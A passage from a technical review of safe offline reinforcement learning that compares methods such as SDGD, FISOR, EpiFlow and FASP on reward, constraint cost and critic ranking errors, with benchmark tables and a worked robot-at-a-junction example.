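| Strength of cost conditioning, w | Weakest reward guidance (reward / cost) | Strongest reward guidance (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.51 / 1.84 |
| 2 | 0.40 / 0.13 | 0.46 / 0.87 |
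| 4 | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.45 / 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.21 |

Strong reward guidance multiplies the constraint cost by 13 when conditioning is weak. When conditioning is strongest, the same guidance lowers reward, perhaps because the guidance and the conditioning work against each other.

Chen and colleagues also swapped the roles of reward and cost, using a cost gradient for safety and conditioning on reward. This version exceeded the cost limit on all five tested tasks. On the hopper it scored 0.18 in reward and 1.92 in cost, compared with 0.63 and 0.34 for SDGD. On CarRun it earned more than twice SDGD's reward, but its cost was 3.84, compared with 0.03 for SDGD. The swap changes how both signals enter the sampler, so the result supports SDGD's arrangement but does not show that noisy cost predictions alone caused the failures.

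Removing reward guidance from SDGD lowered its return, and removing cost conditioning caused it to violate the cost limit. In the main comparison, Chen and colleagues set this limit to 10 on all 38 DSRL tasks and averaged results over three training runs of 20 episodes each.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDGD | 36 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| FISOR | 27 | 0.35 | 1.90 |
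| CAPS | 21 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| CCAC | 20 | 0.18 | 5.38 |
| CDT | 16 | 0.41 | 2.61 |
| TREBI | 15 | 0.28 | 1.94 |

On 21 tasks, SDGD had the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the cost limit. It exceeded the limit on PointCircle1, with a cost of 2.74, and on DroneCircle, where its cost was 4.56 and its reward was slightly negative. FISOR's average cost comes largely from four circle-driving tasks, where its costs ranged from 8 to 16. The original FISOR evaluation did not include these tasks.

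A policy can stay within the limit and still commit many violations. SDGD's measured cost was zero only on HalfCheetah, and on three tasks it was 0.98, or 9.8 per episode. A collision constraint would therefore still need a separate safety layer.

A single trained model also adapted when the limit rose from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode. But SDGD makes only 2.1 decisions per second on a workstation graphics card, so a car moving at 10 metres per second travels almost 5 metres between decisions.

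### Restricted backups in offline learning

FISOR could adopt a restricted backup with a small change. It already trains the safety value before the policy, so it could train the reward critic next and fit V_r only to recorded actions with Q_h ≤ 0. These actions lead only to feasible states, so FISOR would not need reward values for infeasible states.

The reward critic would then depend on the accuracy of the safety critic, Q_h. If Q_h wrongly marks the crossing as safe, the left turn is again credited with the crossing's 10 points. If it wrongly marks the parcel on the right as unsafe, the right turn loses its value, and every earlier state that leads there loses value too. The data may also contain no safe action for some feasible states, for example because nobody waited at the roadside. Training would need a default value for such states, and a low one would be cautious.

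### A joint value for return and safety

Tayal and Tayal (2026), in *Epigraph-Guided Flow Matching for Safe and Performant Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put both requirements into one value. Their method, EpiFlow, adds a required return z to the state. With positive h again meaning a violation, the joint value is

W(s, z) = min over π of max{z − return of π, largest future γᵗ·h(s_t)}

Assuming some policy attains the minimum, W is at most zero exactly when a single policy can earn at least z and stay safe. The largest z for which W is at most zero is therefore the best safe return. After a reward r, the remaining requirement becomes z′ = (z − r)/γ, much like the remaining cost budget in Brahmanage and Kumar's method.

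At the junction, a requirement of 5.4 becomes 6 after either turn. The robot can meet it after turning right but falls 6 short after turning left. EpiFlow's exact value therefore favours the right turn, which removes the ranking error.

Learning W is harder because its recursion, W(s, z) = max{h(s), γ·min over a of W(s′, z′)}, contains no direct reward term, and a discounted safety value that ignores z also satisfies it. Tayal and Tayal found that their learned values barely changed with z. They added a penalty that applies whenever the estimate falls below either z − V_r(s) or the separate safety value.

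V_r in this penalty ignores the constraint and is trained on all recordings. At the roadside, V_r alone would allow a requirement of up to 10. But once the robot has waited and the episode has ended, no reward remains, so the shortfall appears in the bound and the recursion carries it back to the junction. The unconstrained critic is therefore harmless here if the network satisfies both conditions exactly. In practice, the bound is a soft penalty with weight λ, and training covers only a limited range of z.

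The weight had a large effect on the boat task, where rewards closer to zero are better.

| Weight λ | Reward | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −484 | 87.9% |
| 0.25 | −496 | 100% |
| 0.5 | −511 | 100% |
| 1.0 | −616 | 100% |

EpiFlow trains a flow policy on recorded actions, weighting each action by the exponential of its advantage under the joint value. It uses no reward gradient during sampling, so it avoids the cost drift that such gradients cause. But exponential weights never reach zero, so unlike FISOR's mask, they leave unsafe recorded actions with some probability.

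Tayal and Tayal tested EpiFlow on the boat task, five velocity tasks and three car navigation tasks, with 500 starting states each. They report near-zero violations with competitive rewards, and describe FISOR as safe but conservative. EpiFlow differs from FISOR in its safety value, its policy, its weights and how it chooses among candidates, so its higher rewards could have several causes.

### Penalties in the reward critic

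A penalty on forbidden actions can also correct the ranking if it is large enough. In the two-step example, a penalty p on the crossing reduces the value of turning left to 0.9·(10 − p), so the critic ranks left higher until p exceeds 4. RADPO's penalty for predicted risk also lowers the value of actions that lead towards violations, but its strength varies with the multiplier.

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, limit the reward critic's values instead. Their method, FASP, generates additional states and actions with a conditional variational autoencoder. A classifier marks the unsafe ones, and a reconstruction test marks those unlike the recorded data. Training then keeps the reward critic's average value for the marked pairs below one threshold and the cost critic's average value above a second.

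If the penalty lowers the value of the crossing below zero, the policy turns right, because the roadside has a higher value of zero. The lower value can also turn the reward gradient away from forbidden actions, so in principle the penalty addresses both the ranking error and cost drift. But a smooth network may also lower the values of nearby safe actions, which would make the policy more conservative.

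Tao and colleagues derive a threshold that is supposed to place every safe action above every unsafe one. The proof treats the threshold as a reward per step, but training applies it to the critic's total over all future steps. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, γ is 0.99, and an unsafe action leads to a violation within ten steps, the formula gives a threshold of about −1.1. A safe action can have a value as low as −100, well below that threshold. Training also limits only the average value over the marked pairs, so a single unsafe action can remain above the threshold.

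Another weakness is that the safety labels depend on what the recorded driver did next. Each label comes from the highest discounted cost within a fixed number of recorded steps, so a safe turn can be labelled unsafe if the driver then drives recklessly. In the roadside example, the labels would penalise the left turn itself if most recorded robots then crossed. In other cases, they could exclude actions from which a careful policy would have collected more reward.

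### Which experiments isolate the errors

| Remedy | Ranking error | Cost drift | Experimental isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted backup | Removed if the safe action sets are exact | Not addressed | Yes, in a small hand-built problem |
| Training through the layer (FAITH) | Removed with a perfect filter and optimal training | Not addressed | No, the compared methods differ in other ways |
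| Relabelled rewards (SDGD) | Reduced if the forbidden action falls within the first f steps | Reduced under the alignment condition | Yes for cost drift |
| Joint value (EpiFlow) | Removed if the value is exact | Avoided, since sampling uses no reward gradient | No, several components change together |
| Penalty in the reward critic (FASP) | Removed if the penalty is strong enough | Can be reduced | Not by the benchmark comparison, since the cost critic changes too |

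The size of the ranking error in FISOR is unknown. In their ablations, Zheng and colleagues replaced the safety value, the objective in infeasible states and the diffusion policy, but left the reward backup unchanged. One could measure the error directly by training a second reward critic on the same recordings with the restricted backup and keeping everything else fixed. The difference should be larger in tasks with goals behind hazards than in the velocity tasks, because the forbidden reward there lies along only some routes.
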